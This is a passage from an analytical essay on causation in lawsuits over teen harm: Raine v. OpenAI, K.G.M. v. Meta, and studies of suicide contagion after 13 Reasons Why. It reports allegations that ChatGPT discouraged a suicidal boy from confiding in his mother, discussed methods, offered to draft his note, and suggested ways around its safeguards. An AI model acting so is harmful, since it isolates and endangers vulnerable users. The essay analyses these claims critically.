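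The right comparison here is a search engine, so the investigator would need his browsing history and the contents of his other devices. The claim would be weaker if he had already read the same facts elsewhere, or if what he did differed from what ChatGPT had described. On 10 March he told ChatGPT that he had prepared to end his life many times but had never gone through with it, so he evidently knew something before the most detailed exchanges.

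The comparison with a search engine no longer holds after Adam's first attempt. The family alleges that he went back to ChatGPT to find out why he had survived, and that it discussed the attempt with him. No search engine in ordinary use would have done that. OpenAI says that Adam bypassed the safeguards, while the family says that ChatGPT itself suggested how to do so. Anyone reading the chat log should be able to see who raised it first.

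### Advice about his mother

On 27 March, after a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, Adam described it to ChatGPT. ChatGPT allegedly replied that for now it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so somebody would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave one.

This exchange is the complaint's strongest evidence of causation. A user's despair may only explain why he turned to the chatbot, but here the user was considering a step that could have saved him, and ChatGPT advised against it. The useful comparison is with a reply that urged him to wake his mother, or at least didn't discourage him from taking that step, rather than with a search engine.

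To learn whether the advice worked, an investigator would check whether Adam wrote again about telling anyone. But he may have left the sign anyway, or talked to his mother the next day, without mentioning it to ChatGPT. The investigator would have to ask his family and friends. His parents read the log before they sued, so it is too late to interview them before they see it.

OpenAI's point about ignored cries for help is most relevant to this claim. If Adam kept reaching out after 27 March, the advice did not silence him, and if people ignored him, asking for help once more might have failed too. OpenAI says he made these appeals in the "days and weeks" before his death, which could mean before or after the advice. The complaint includes one incident from before the advice, which Adam described to ChatGPT on 24 March. He said he had tried to let his mother see an injury and she had said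 nothing. Two days earlier, he had written that ChatGPT was the only one who knew about his suicide attempts. These messages record what he believed, but they cannot establish whether his mother saw the injury or whether the people he approached understood what he was asking.

### Time away from other people

Adam's use allegedly grew from under an hour a day in December to 3.7 hours a day by March. In one reply, ChatGPT told him that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, but that ChatGPT had seen everything. The log shows the flattery and how long he spent chatting, but not what he would otherwise have done with that time. Many sessions ran past two in the morning, when the rest of the household was presumably asleep, so they may have replaced sleep more than time with other people.

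An investigator could compare what happened with how Adam's life might have gone without any chatbot, or with the same homework helper but without its memory and intimate manner. The second comparison is closer to what a court would ask about. For either, the investigator would need his messages to friends, his school attendance and some account of how he spent his evenings before September 2024.

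The order of events would matter most. If Adam Raine stopped writing to friends before his use of ChatGPT grew, withdrawal probably led him to the chatbot. If the friendships carried on as before, ChatGPT did little to replace them. He reported feeling numb and lonely in late autumn, when he still used ChatGPT for less than an hour a day by his family's own figures. That supports OpenAI's view that his distress came first, but ChatGPT may still have deepened it afterwards.

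### The last two days

In the exchange that the family emphasises most, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he did not owe them survival and offered to help him write a letter. The family's side has given three dates for this exchange. The introduction to the *First Amended Complaint* puts it five days before his death, and a later paragraph puts it in the early hours of 10 April, about a day before. Edelson's reply to OpenAI put the offer in his last hours. The chat log can show which date is correct, and the date matters because a longer gap leaves more room for other influences.

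ChatGPT offered to help with the letter "before August" because Adam had named 1 August as the day he would die. He died the day after the offer, if the second date is right. He therefore died in April, earlier than he had planned, which helps the family's case because hastening a death still counts as causing it. But he had already made four attempts when he discussed that plan, so the date is a poor guide to what he would have done. Something may also have happened on 10 April that he never mentioned in the chat.

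The family's lawyers quote ChatGPT's last reply to Adam Raine in several places, mostly using parts that treat his wish to die as understandable and even as his own to embrace. In a paragraph about OpenAI's rules, they quote another part of the reply, in which ChatGPT asked him to talk "before you lean into anything final". The family reads this as one more attempt to keep him engaged, but OpenAI could read it as an attempt to delay him.

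The natural comparison is with a reply that told him plainly to stop and wake somebody. Researchers can run the conversation again on another model to see what it would have written, but not to see what Adam would have done. The evidence outside the log would include whether he read the reply, whether he contacted anyone else that night, and when he died. If he had put the device down before the reply arrived, it could not have encouraged him, though earlier replies still could have. (OpenAI might also argue that his suicide was a superseding cause whatever the replies contained.)

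### A conversation that nobody stopped

The family argues that OpenAI could have ended these conversations, as ChatGPT already did when users asked for copyrighted text. That shows OpenAI could have built such a cut-off, but it is much less clear that it would have kept Adam alive. After ChatGPT shut him out, he might have gone to his parents, to another chatbot or to nobody.

Alerting Adam's parents is a more promising alternative. He had written that he wanted someone to find out and try to stop him. This is unusually direct evidence of how he might have responded to an interruption, and it supports his parents' case.

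It is harder to say what would have triggered the alert. If the scores existed at the time, 23 messages would have met a threshold of above 90 per cent, but the last image Adam uploaded allegedly scored zero. An investigator would need OpenAI's internal records to learn when the 23 messages were sent, whether any employee saw them, and whom the company could have contacted. OpenAI announced parental controls only after the lawsuit. The claim would be weaker if all the high scores came from the last few hours, or if Adam had another account that no alert would have covered.

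The lawyers prefer OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, under which ChatGPT was supposed to answer some requests with "I can't answer that". In May 2024, OpenAI replaced these with rules that ChatGPT should offer support and crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

The old guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The lawyers take that to mean any discussion of suicide, but the wording fits a request for a method much better than it fits a boy saying he is in despair. A flat refusal could be worse for him than a sympathetic reply with a telephone number. The February change also cannot explain conversations about methods that the family dates to January. Under the newer rules, ChatGPT was still not allowed to encourage or enable self-harm,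 so the fairest comparison may be with a GPT-4o that followed those rules.

### The referrals to help

The hundred referrals OpenAI cites need the same scrutiny. A reviewer could use the log to check when each one came, how ChatGPT worded it and what Adam wrote next. The reviewer could also count how many came in the same reply as harmful information, as the family alleges some did. To judge a referral's effect, the reviewer would compare the conversation with how it would have gone without that referral.

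If a referral helped Adam Raine, there might be evidence outside the chat log, such as a call to a crisis line, a doctor's appointment or a talk with a relative soon afterwards. If he had said he would act that night and the log then showed several hours of silence after a referral, that would be weaker evidence that the referral had helped him get through the night. If he dismissed every referral, they may still help OpenAI argue that it took some care, but they did not protect him.

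ChatGPT's helpful replies could also have kept Raine alive on some nights in March and failed to in April. ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death, because helpful replies do not necessarily undo the effect of harmful ones. A hundred suggestions to confide in someone would have helped him little if the one reply he followed told him not to confide in his mother.

### Suicidal thoughts since the age of eleven

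Shortly before he died, Adam told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven. OpenAI treats this history as an alternative explanation for his death. But if the thoughts began at eleven, he had lived with them for about five years, so they were not enough by themselves to cause his death during that time. Under the component-cause model, the thoughts and ChatGPT's replies may both have been parts of a set of causes that was sufficient only in combination. American courts also generally hold a careless defendant responsible even when the victim was unusually vulnerable.

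The history still affects how likely it is that the replies mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one boy without such a history has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying by suicide in a given spring, and that another with a long history has a chance of 20 in 10,000. If a chatbot's replies add 2 in 10,000 to either risk, the attributable fractions are

2/3 ≈ 67 per cent for the first boy, and 2/22 ≈ 9 per cent for the second.

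If the replies instead triple each boy's risk, the fraction is two-thirds for both. So earlier suicidal thoughts weaken the case if a chatbot adds a fixed amount of risk to everyone, but not if it multiplies each person's existing risk. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. The fractions are also minimums, and the conversation itself can raise or lower the probability.

Neither a long history nor a large number of messages about suicide establishes whether the chatbot contributed to Adam's death. Someone in worsening distress would write more about suicide whether the chatbot was harmful, useless or helpful. The count would be informative only with a comparison, such as how often equally distressed teenagers who survived wrote the same things, or how Adam's messages changed after particular replies.

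### California's law against aiding suicide

Anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide" commits a felony under section 401(a) of the California Penal Code. The Raines cite this section in their civil claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue over business practices that break other laws.

The section's wording covers what the defendant did and intended. It does not require proof that the dead person would otherwise have lived, so that question, which dominates the rest of the case, matters much less to this claim. The family must instead show that the help or encouragement was deliberate, which is difficult when the words came from software. The lawyers point to OpenAI's design choices, but deciding that a chatbot should not quit a conversation is very different from deliberately encouraging a particular boy to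 die. A court might attribute the chatbot's replies to the company, but it would still have to decide whose intention made them deliberate.

The claim is also worth much less. The parents are using it to seek Adam's subscription fees and orders that would change how ChatGPT works, and they must show that the unlawful practice caused him to lose money. Damages for his death depend on their other claims, which require proof that OpenAI's conduct caused the death. They would still need to prove causation if they used section 401(a) to show negligence, because under California's evidence code, courts presume carelessness from a statutory violation only if the violation proximately caused the harm.

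### Where the litigation stands

*Raine* is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, which puts separately filed California cases before one judge. The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which Judge Stephen Murphy signed on 3 February, covers twelve cases. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over the killing of Suzanne Adams.

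Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing plaintiffs, describes the shared question as whether GPT-4o is a defective product. Even after a ruling on that, causation would still have to be decided in each case. Several of the plaintiffs are alive and are suing over other psychological harm, so the general question of whether ChatGPT can cause suicide does not arise in every case.

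Judge Schulman issued an order on leadership in August 2026. Such orders settle which lawyers act for the plaintiffs as a group and do not decide any claim. The court appears not to have ruled on causation in *Raine* or announced a trial date yet.

More cases have followed, as OpenAI said the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analyse these suits and five private complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, and note that many of the states' accusations resemble their recently settled claims against Meta. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

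## K.G.M. v. Meta: how a jury came to find a causal link

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman. She is identified in court papers as K.G.M., and her lawyers called her Kaley. Her case is about social media and she is alive, but the verdict is the nearest equivalent to a jury verdict on causation in *Garcia* or *Raine*, neither of which has produced one.

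Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes the harm as depression and anxiety. Kaley also testified that she had developed body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours, and that two of the twelve consistently disagreed with the other ten about liability, though only nine had to agree. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It also decided that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and awarded her another $3 million in punitive damages. It put 70 per cent of the responsibility on Meta and 30 per cent on YouTube. TikTok and Snap, which Kaley had also sued, settled before the trial.

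The vote does not show how sure the jurors were. Ten people who each thought the link slightly more likely than not would return the same verdict as ten who had no doubt of it. The 70/30 split also does not mean that Instagram caused 70 per cent of Kaley's depression. If she became ill because several things acted together, no percentage of her illness can be assigned to each one, but a jury can still decide how to divide responsibility and damages.

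K.G.M.'s lawyers had to prove both general causation (that social media can harm young people's mental health) and specific causation (that Instagram and YouTube had harmed hers).

### The evidence that social media can do harm

Before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated California cases against social media companies, considered whether jurors could hear the plaintiffs' eleven experts on general causation. She admitted ten in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), an 87-page ruling of 22 September 2025. One of the ten, the former Meta manager Arturo Béjar, could testify that certain features encourage excessive use, but not that such use leads to mental illness. The other nine could give an opinion on whether it does.

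The psychologist Jean Twenge sorted the research into four kinds:

- Time-series studies follow trends in whole populations. Twenge used surveys such as Monitoring the Future, which has questioned American 12th graders every year since 1976. Loneliness and depressive symptoms rose suddenly in the early 2010s, as social media spread. Twenge argued that no other explanation fits the timing nearly as well, but other things changed in those years too.
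- Correlational studies compare heavier and lighter users, usually at a single time. They find more depression among heavier users, especially girls, which is also what one would expect if unhappy teenagers spend more time online.
- Longitudinal studies question the same teenagers more than once. Twenge cited some in which social media use at one time predicted depression later. This helps with the order of events, though a third factor, such as trouble at home, could still produce both.
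- Experiments assign people at random to give up or cut down on social media. Those who did so for two weeks or more were less lonely and less depressed. Random assignment removes confounding by distress, but the participants know which group they are in, and some may report feeling better because they expect to.

Other experts added brain-imaging studies and the companies' internal research. The psychologist Gary Goldfield reviewed only meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

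Several experts then applied the Bradford Hill factors, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. They include the strength and consistency of the association, whether the supposed cause came first, and whether more exposure brings more harm. Twenge concluded that social media satisfies all nine. Her conclusion is hard to accept for specificity, which is whether an exposure goes with one particular outcome, because the experts linked social media to depression, anxiety, eating disorders, lost sleep and more. The companies complained that Goldfield had not done a Bradford Hill analysis since graduate school and that Twenge had learned of the method from another expert's blog post. Kuhl did not think either fact was a reason to exclude them.

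### Correlation, small effects and content

The companies' most familiar objection was that correlation does not establish cause. The paediatrician Dimitri Christakis, for example, cited a survey of American high school students in which frequent users of social media had a 21 per cent higher risk of having seriously considered suicide. He conceded that sadness might lead to social media use, or, more probably, that each feeds the other. Even if the whole difference were an effect of social media, the attributable fraction would be

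(1.21 − 1) / 1.21 ≈ 17 per cent.

That is a minimum, but it is so far below one half that the survey alone could not prove causation in an individual's case. General causation requires much less, only that the product can cause such harm.

Kuhl relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway*, a 2024 case about a railway worker who died of lymphoma after exposure to diesel exhaust. The trial judge had excluded the family's experts because no study had concluded that diesel exhaust causes that cancer. The appeal court reversed the decision, holding that epidemiology finds associations, that experts must use judgement to decide whether an association is causal, and that they may reach a conclusion no published study has stated. Kuhl therefore let the experts rely on many imperfect studies together. The psychiatrist Ramin Mojtabai compared this to filling in a jigsaw puzzle.

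The comparison to a puzzle works when the studies have different weaknesses. If the results of fifty surveys all reflect the effect of distress rather than that of social media, combining them only makes the wrong estimate more precise. The experiments do not share this problem, so they matter more than an equal number of surveys. Mojtabai acknowledged that a meta-analysis does not fix the limitations of the studies in it, though he considered its results more reliable than those of any single study.

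The size of the effect was also in dispute. In a 2019 paper, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and teenagers' well-being, and argued that this was too small to matter. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.003, so differences in hours would account for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in well-being. Twenge replied that the paper looked mainly at screen time in general, and that its result for social media pointed the same way as other studies. Both sides are partly right. A tiny average effect could conceal serious harm to a few teenagers, but slight confounding could also produce a correlation that small even if social media harmed no one.

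The companies pointed out that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. They also cited a 2025 paper, co-written by the plaintiffs' expert Eva Telzer, that called the associations with well-being inconclusive. Telzer explained some of her earlier caution by saying the evidence had grown very quickly. Kuhl left these points for cross-examination. She also declined to fault experts for ignoring the benefits of social media, because a product that helps some people can still harm others.

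Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The companies' objection most specific to these cases was that the experts could not separate harm done by posts from harm done by features such as endless scrolling, since nobody would scroll through a blank screen. Kuhl answered that even if content was a but-for cause of the harm, that does not protect a company whose design was also a substantial factor. She gave the example of a woman who becomes depressed after losing her job and getting divorced at about the same time. Her former employer may still have to pay for its part in her depression.

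That answers the legal objection, but Kuhl also reasoned that when studies find harm without accounting for what teenagers were viewing, this tends to suggest that design is responsible. The inference is weak because a study that ignores content averages over it, and if enough teenagers see upsetting posts, the average will show harm whatever the features do. The right comparison would show two groups the same posts with different features. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot, another of the plaintiffs' experts, could not name a study that had done this, and said content and features were too intertwined.

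Kuhl did not decide whether the experts were correct. Under California law, a judge at this stage "does not resolve scientific controversies" and excludes only opinions that are speculative or lack a reasonable basis. A judge who doubted that social media causes depression could have written the same ruling, and the companies were free to call their own experts.

### Why one expert could not testify

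The psychologist Lotte Rubaek leads work on self-harm in the Capital Region of Denmark and had served on Meta's advisory board on suicide and self-injury. She would have testified that social media can predispose children to self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. Kuhl excluded her as an expert on general causation because she had not systematically reviewed the research or studied how the platforms' features affect young people. The plaintiffs also could not show how her experience treating patients supported a conclusion about notifications or beauty filters.

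Kuhl did not doubt her skill as a clinician, but treated diagnosing a patient and judging what contributed to that patient's injury as different from deciding what a product does to people in general. A therapist sees the teenagers who became ill but not the equally heavy users who stayed well, which is the same problem as in a psychological autopsy without controls. Psychiatrists who have treated people after long conversations with chatbots can expect the same objection.

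### From teenagers in general to Kaley

According to the Los Angeles County Superior Court ruling, a different expert who knows the plaintiff's history normally gives an opinion on whether the product harmed that person. But juries may assess emotional distress without an expert, and Kaley could describe her own distress.

K.G.M. told the jury that she had been on social media "all day long" as a child. She had started on YouTube at six and on Instagram at nine or eleven (news reports differ). She compared herself constantly with other people, used filters to improve her appearance, and ran to the bathroom at school to count the "likes" on her posts. She withdrew from friends and family. Her lawyers unrolled a 35-foot collage of her selfies in front of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Jurors also heard from therapists.

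This testimony connected her symptoms with particular features. Filters and like counts are part of the apps' design, so jurors could consider them and still follow the instruction to disregard the posts and videos she had seen. But Kaley was looking back on her childhood as a plaintiff, and she knew no better than anyone else what she would have been like without the apps. The internal documents had a different weakness. According to one memo, 11-year-olds were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to rival apps. That is evidence of what Meta knew about children's habits, but it doesn't show whether the habit made Kaley ill.

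Meta blamed K.G.M.'s turbulent home life. The companies' lawyers pointed to emotional and physical abuse mentioned in her medical records and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Meta added that none of her therapists had identified it as "the cause", but the jury had to apply a less strict test than that. The omission from the records is more relevant, though its weight depends on whether anyone had asked her about social media. Sewell Setzer's therapist, for example, didn't know about the chatbot app he was using.

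YouTube's argument seems stronger, but it relied on a figure that is weak evidence about the years when Kaley was six or ten. Its data showed that she had spent an average of about one minute a day on Shorts, the short videos that scroll without end. That is a very small dose, if the harm depends on the dose. But Shorts launched only in 2020, when she was about fourteen and her use of YouTube was already falling.

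Abuse at home and compulsive use of Instagram could both have been but-for causes of K.G.M.'s depression. The abuse could even have driven her to the app. To win on this point, the companies needed jurors to think she would have been just as ill without their products, and ten of the twelve did not.

### How much jurors may hear about other causes

In April 2026, after the verdict, Kuhl ruled on the same issue in a later plaintiff's case. She refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes of that plaintiff's harm, such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). In another case, she heard argument that the plaintiff's own admissions undermined causation.

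It would be difficult to run a fair trial without evidence about the rest of the person's life, because jurors need it to judge what would have happened without the product. But they may assume that only one cause can matter, and conclude that because the assault was plainly worse than the app, the app made no difference. A lawsuit over a mental illness also exposes the most painful parts of the plaintiff's history to the company being sued. Bereaved parents in a chatbot case would have to accept this exposure on behalf of a child who can no longer explain what happened.

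Judges can restrict the defence's experts as well. On 30 March 2026, five days after the verdict, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in a case from the separate federal litigation, brought by Kentucky's Breathitt County School District. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that she excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts. This left the companies unable to present expert testimony, at a trial due in June, that social media is not harmful to children. She allowed some testimony about content. The ruling does not establish that social media is harmful. The school district would still have to prove its case, and the companies could still cross-examine its experts.

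### Appeals and settlements

Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict. She refused in June, finding substantial evidence that Kaley was "harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any of the content" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July (ABC News, 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*). Meta expects to win on Section 230 and free speech, and if it does, the verdict could be overturned without any court deciding that the jury was wrong about causation.

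Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case that helps the parties estimate what similar claims are worth. By June there were more than 3,300 similar claims in the California courts and about 2,400 in the federal litigation. The next Los Angeles trial was due to start in the summer. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Meta Dodges Second Teen Harm Trial as Plaintiff Drops Case* that the plaintiff, a 15-year-old from Florida known as R.K.C., dropped her claim days before the trial, after the other companies had settled. Nobody gave a public reason for the withdrawal.

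In October, lawyers began choosing a jury for another trial. Meta settled on 30 October, leaving Snap as the only defendant, as Law360 reports in *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap settled on 2 November. The two plaintiffs were teenagers who blamed years of compulsive scrolling and posting, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). Kaley's verdict therefore remained the only one from these Los Angeles trials, and it does not show how often such claims succeed. Companies decide which cases to settle, and a second jury with different evidence about a different childhood could have reached the opposite verdict.

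Meta also settled with the states. On 26 August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). The terms in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) include:

- daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off;
- a default block on the apps at night;
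- muted notifications during school hours;
- new controls for parents.

These measures follow the plaintiffs' theory closely, since they restrict how and when teenagers use the apps rather than what they see. But this settlement, like the one in *Garcia*, is not evidence about cause. Meta says that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another, and has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. If Meta is right, a limit on Instagram alone may do little for a teenager's sleep or mood, and the same would be true of a safeguard that only one chatbot company adopts.

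### What would carry over to chatbots

A California jury in a chatbot case would get the same instruction on causation. Adam Raine's parents, like Kaley, need to show that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and their lawyers, like hers, blame the product's design. *Garner* should help them too. The appeal court wrote that the first people a new product harms should not lose their day in court because the research is unfinished, and chatbot plaintiffs are in roughly that position.

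Even when research is unfinished, an expert needs some to rely on. Kaley's side could draw on surveys going back decades, repeated measurements of the same teenagers, randomised experiments and enough meta-analyses for Goldfield to review nothing else. Researchers have published few studies of chatbots and suicide. An expert who relied on one striking result could be excluded, as the California courts excluded an expert in the *Onglyza Product Cases*, which Kuhl also discussed. He relied on a single trial in which a diabetes drug was unexpectedly associated with heart failure, admitted that the finding might be due to chance, and did not consider other human studies that had found no such link.

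Chatbots also may not be similar enough to study together. Kuhl let the experts treat Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube as a group because the plaintiffs alleged that their features were much alike and the companies offered little evidence that they differed. OpenAI could offer more evidence of differences, because a general assistant is unlike an app for romantic role-play, and a new model may respond to a suicidal user differently from the one it replaced.

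The harm is also different. Depression comes in degrees, so Instagram could contribute to Kaley's by making it somewhat worse. But a chatbot that makes someone somewhat more hopeless has caused that person's death only if the added hopelessness changed whether or when they died. A family could therefore prove that a chatbot made someone more hopeless without proving that it caused the death.

Chatbot plaintiffs have one clear advantage over Kaley because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. Other people had made most of what Kaley saw, so her lawyers had to build their case around scrolling and notifications. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to be merely passing on what others have written. If a court agrees, jurors could consider the replies themselves as a cause, which would give them far more specific evidence than Kaley's jury had. But a cruel or reckless reply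 might shock them so much that they never consider whether the person would have lived without it.

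## 13 Reasons Why: measuring suicide contagion from a television series

An expert who wants to tell a jury that chatbots can cause suicide will have to argue partly from research on other media, because there are few studies of chatbots. The largest body of this research is on suicide contagion, a rise in suicides that follows exposure to another suicide, in person or through the media. Researchers also call it the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, who ends his life. A number of young readers reportedly did the same.

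Phillips (1974), in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*, showed that suicides in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 1968 rose immediately after newspapers publicised a suicide. The rise was larger when the story got more publicity, and was mostly limited to the area where it ran. These two patterns are better evidence that publicity caused the rise than the rise itself, since the effects of a recession or a bad winter would not match where newspapers circulated. Editors also decided how much publicity to give a death, so the amount did not depend on how distressed readers were.

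*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the better studies published since then. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13 per cent (95 per cent interval 8 to 18). The University of Bristol calculates that this would mean around 70 more deaths in the UK, which had about 542 suicides a month in 2018. Where reports gave the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30 per cent (18 to 44). For suicide reporting in general, each additional article was associated with 0.2 per cent more suicides, and the interval included zero. The celebrity studies differed a good deal, and there were signs that some studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, so 13 per cent may be too high.

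The same meta-analysis offers three explanations. Readers may identify with the dead person, come to see suicide as an acceptable response to trouble, or learn about a method. The first explanation fits the finding that suicides rose more in studies of entertainers (17 per cent) than in studies of other celebrities (8 per cent). *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) also found that South Koreans reacted more strongly to the suicide of a celebrity of their own gender.

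### Stories of people who coped

Media stories can also protect people. The Papageno effect, named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis. *Is the narrative the message?* reports that suicides declined after these stories, increased after harmful ones, and changed little after others. It also cites a study of a song by the rapper Logic whose title was the number of an American crisis line. Calls to the line increased greatly, and suicides fell when people discussed the song most on social media. General reporting may have shown almost no association because it included both protective and harmful stories, whose effects cancelled out.

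Researchers can test hopeful stories in randomised trials. Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 299 teenagers to watch either a video about a boy who got help with his suicidal thoughts or one unrelated to mental health, in *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*. Earlier trials used suicidal thoughts as their main outcome, according to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*. Researchers can't ethically assign teenagers to a story expected to make them suicidal, and suicide is too rare for a trial of a few hundred people to measure. The evidence of harm therefore comes mostly from comparing suicides before and after a story appeared.

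### The method, step by step

On 31 March 2017, Netflix released all thirteen episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a 17-year-old girl who dies by suicide and leaves recordings for the people she blames. Suicide prevention organisations objected that the series showed her death graphically and made asking for help look futile. Two research teams later used national death records to investigate whether suicides had increased. Both used an interrupted time series, which works as follows:

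1. Count the suicides in each month for several years before the release.
2. Fit a model to those counts that captures the long-term trend and the seasons. (Among American teenagers, suicides are lowest in summer.)
3. Extend the model past the release to forecast what would have happened without the series.
4. Compare the forecast with the actual counts.
5. Repeat the comparison for something the series should not have affected, such as suicides among older adults.

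The forecast is the counterfactual. Instead of finding comparable people who did not watch, researchers compare the population with a projection of its own past. In one common version, they estimate everything in a single equation:

log(rate in month *t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + season + *c* × (1 if after the release, otherwise 0) + *d* × (months since the release)

Here *b* is the trend before the release, *c* is the sudden step at the release, and *d* is any change in the trend afterwards. The rate ratio is *e* to the power *c*, so a ratio of 1.29 means that the rate jumped to 29 per cent above the level expected from the trend and season.

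The method accounts well for slow changes, which the trend absorbs, but it cannot distinguish the effect of the series from that of other events in the same weeks. For example, Logic released his song on 28 April 2017, four weeks after the series. Events unrelated to suicide can also confound the estimate. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (Krumsvik, Høydal and Høydal, 2026) cites a study in which suicides in Norway rose by 105 per cent in the week after the terrorist attacks of July 2011.

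### Two studies of the same spring

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, studied Americans aged 10 to 17 from 2013 to 2017. The suicide rate in April 2017 was the highest of any month in those five years, and the rate ratio for the step increase after the series' release was 1.29 (95 per cent interval 1.09 to 1.53). Using a separate forecast, they estimated 195 additional deaths between April and December. They found no significant increase among older age groups. Their other control, homicides of 10- to 17-year-olds, showed no increase either (rate ratio 1.01), but the interval of 0.82 to 1.24 doesn't rule out a sizeable one.

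The researchers had expected a larger effect in girls because the main character is a girl. The ratio was 1.35 for boys (1.12 to 1.64) and 1.15 for girls (0.89 to 1.50), and they described the association as restricted to boys. This overstates the result, because the girls' interval includes 1.35 and the data are therefore compatible with the same effect in both sexes.

In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019), Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues used a wider age range (10 to 19) and records going back to 1999. Netflix did not share viewing figures, so they used Twitter and Instagram posts to judge when people watched the series. Of the Twitter users who mentioned it between April and June, 84 per cent first did so in April, and interest was negligible after June. They therefore looked for an increase over those three months, and estimated 94 additional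 deaths (39 to 150), or 13.3 per cent more than expected (5.5 to 21.1). The increase was 12.4 per cent for boys and young men (3.1 to 21.8) and 21.7 per cent for girls and young women (7.3 to 36.2). The overall increase was concentrated in a different method from the one in the series, so there is little sign of direct copying.

They report no excess among people over 19, and take this as a sign that the series was responsible. But their three-month estimates for men and women in their twenties and for those aged 30 or over were also about 2 to 7 per cent above expectation, although none of the four was statistically significant. If suicides rose slightly at all ages that spring, part of the teenage excess was unrelated to a series aimed at teenagers.

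### The rise in March

Bridge and colleagues also found that suicides among 10- to 17-year-olds were significantly above the forecast in March 2017, when the series was available only on the last day of the month. Netflix said that suicides among girls had also spiked in November 2016 and March 2017, before the release, according to AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019).

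In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study* (2020), the communication researcher Daniel Romer adjusted boys' monthly suicide rates for a curved trend and for the tendency of neighbouring months to have similar rates. The April rate was still elevated by 0.17 deaths per 100,000 boys (0.01 to 0.34), but it was no higher than the March rate, and there was no significant increase over the three months after the release. For girls, Romer found a non-significant increase in April and no similar increase in March. He considered this better evidence of contagion than the boys' result, because girls were more likely to identify with the main character.

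In a *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied that both of their models had allowed for trends and seasons, and that Romer had ignored the seasons. They pointed out that Romer had reproduced their main result for April, that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, and that Netflix had advertised the series to young people throughout March. In their original paper, they had tried either leaving March out or counting it as part of the period after the release, and the results were consistent.

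Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that a trailer would have needed as strong an effect as the series. Google searches about suicide did not noticeably increase until April, and conversations with a crisis text line did not change in March, so there was little sign of such an effect. Romer also wrote that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had found no association for girls in April, but their paper estimates 16 additional deaths (3.5 to 28.4), although that result narrowly missed significance in a check with transformed data.

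Romer seems right about the trailer. Whatever raised suicides in March may well have continued into April, and monthly counts cannot separate its effect from that of the series. Romer suggested using weekly counts, which could show whether the March rise had ended before the series came out. The finding of no lasting effect is less convincing, because Romer fitted the trend to all sixty months, including the nine after the release. If the series raised suicides for the rest of the year, those deaths would have pulled the fitted trend upwards, and subtracting the trend would have removed part of the effect.

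### How the baseline changes the answer

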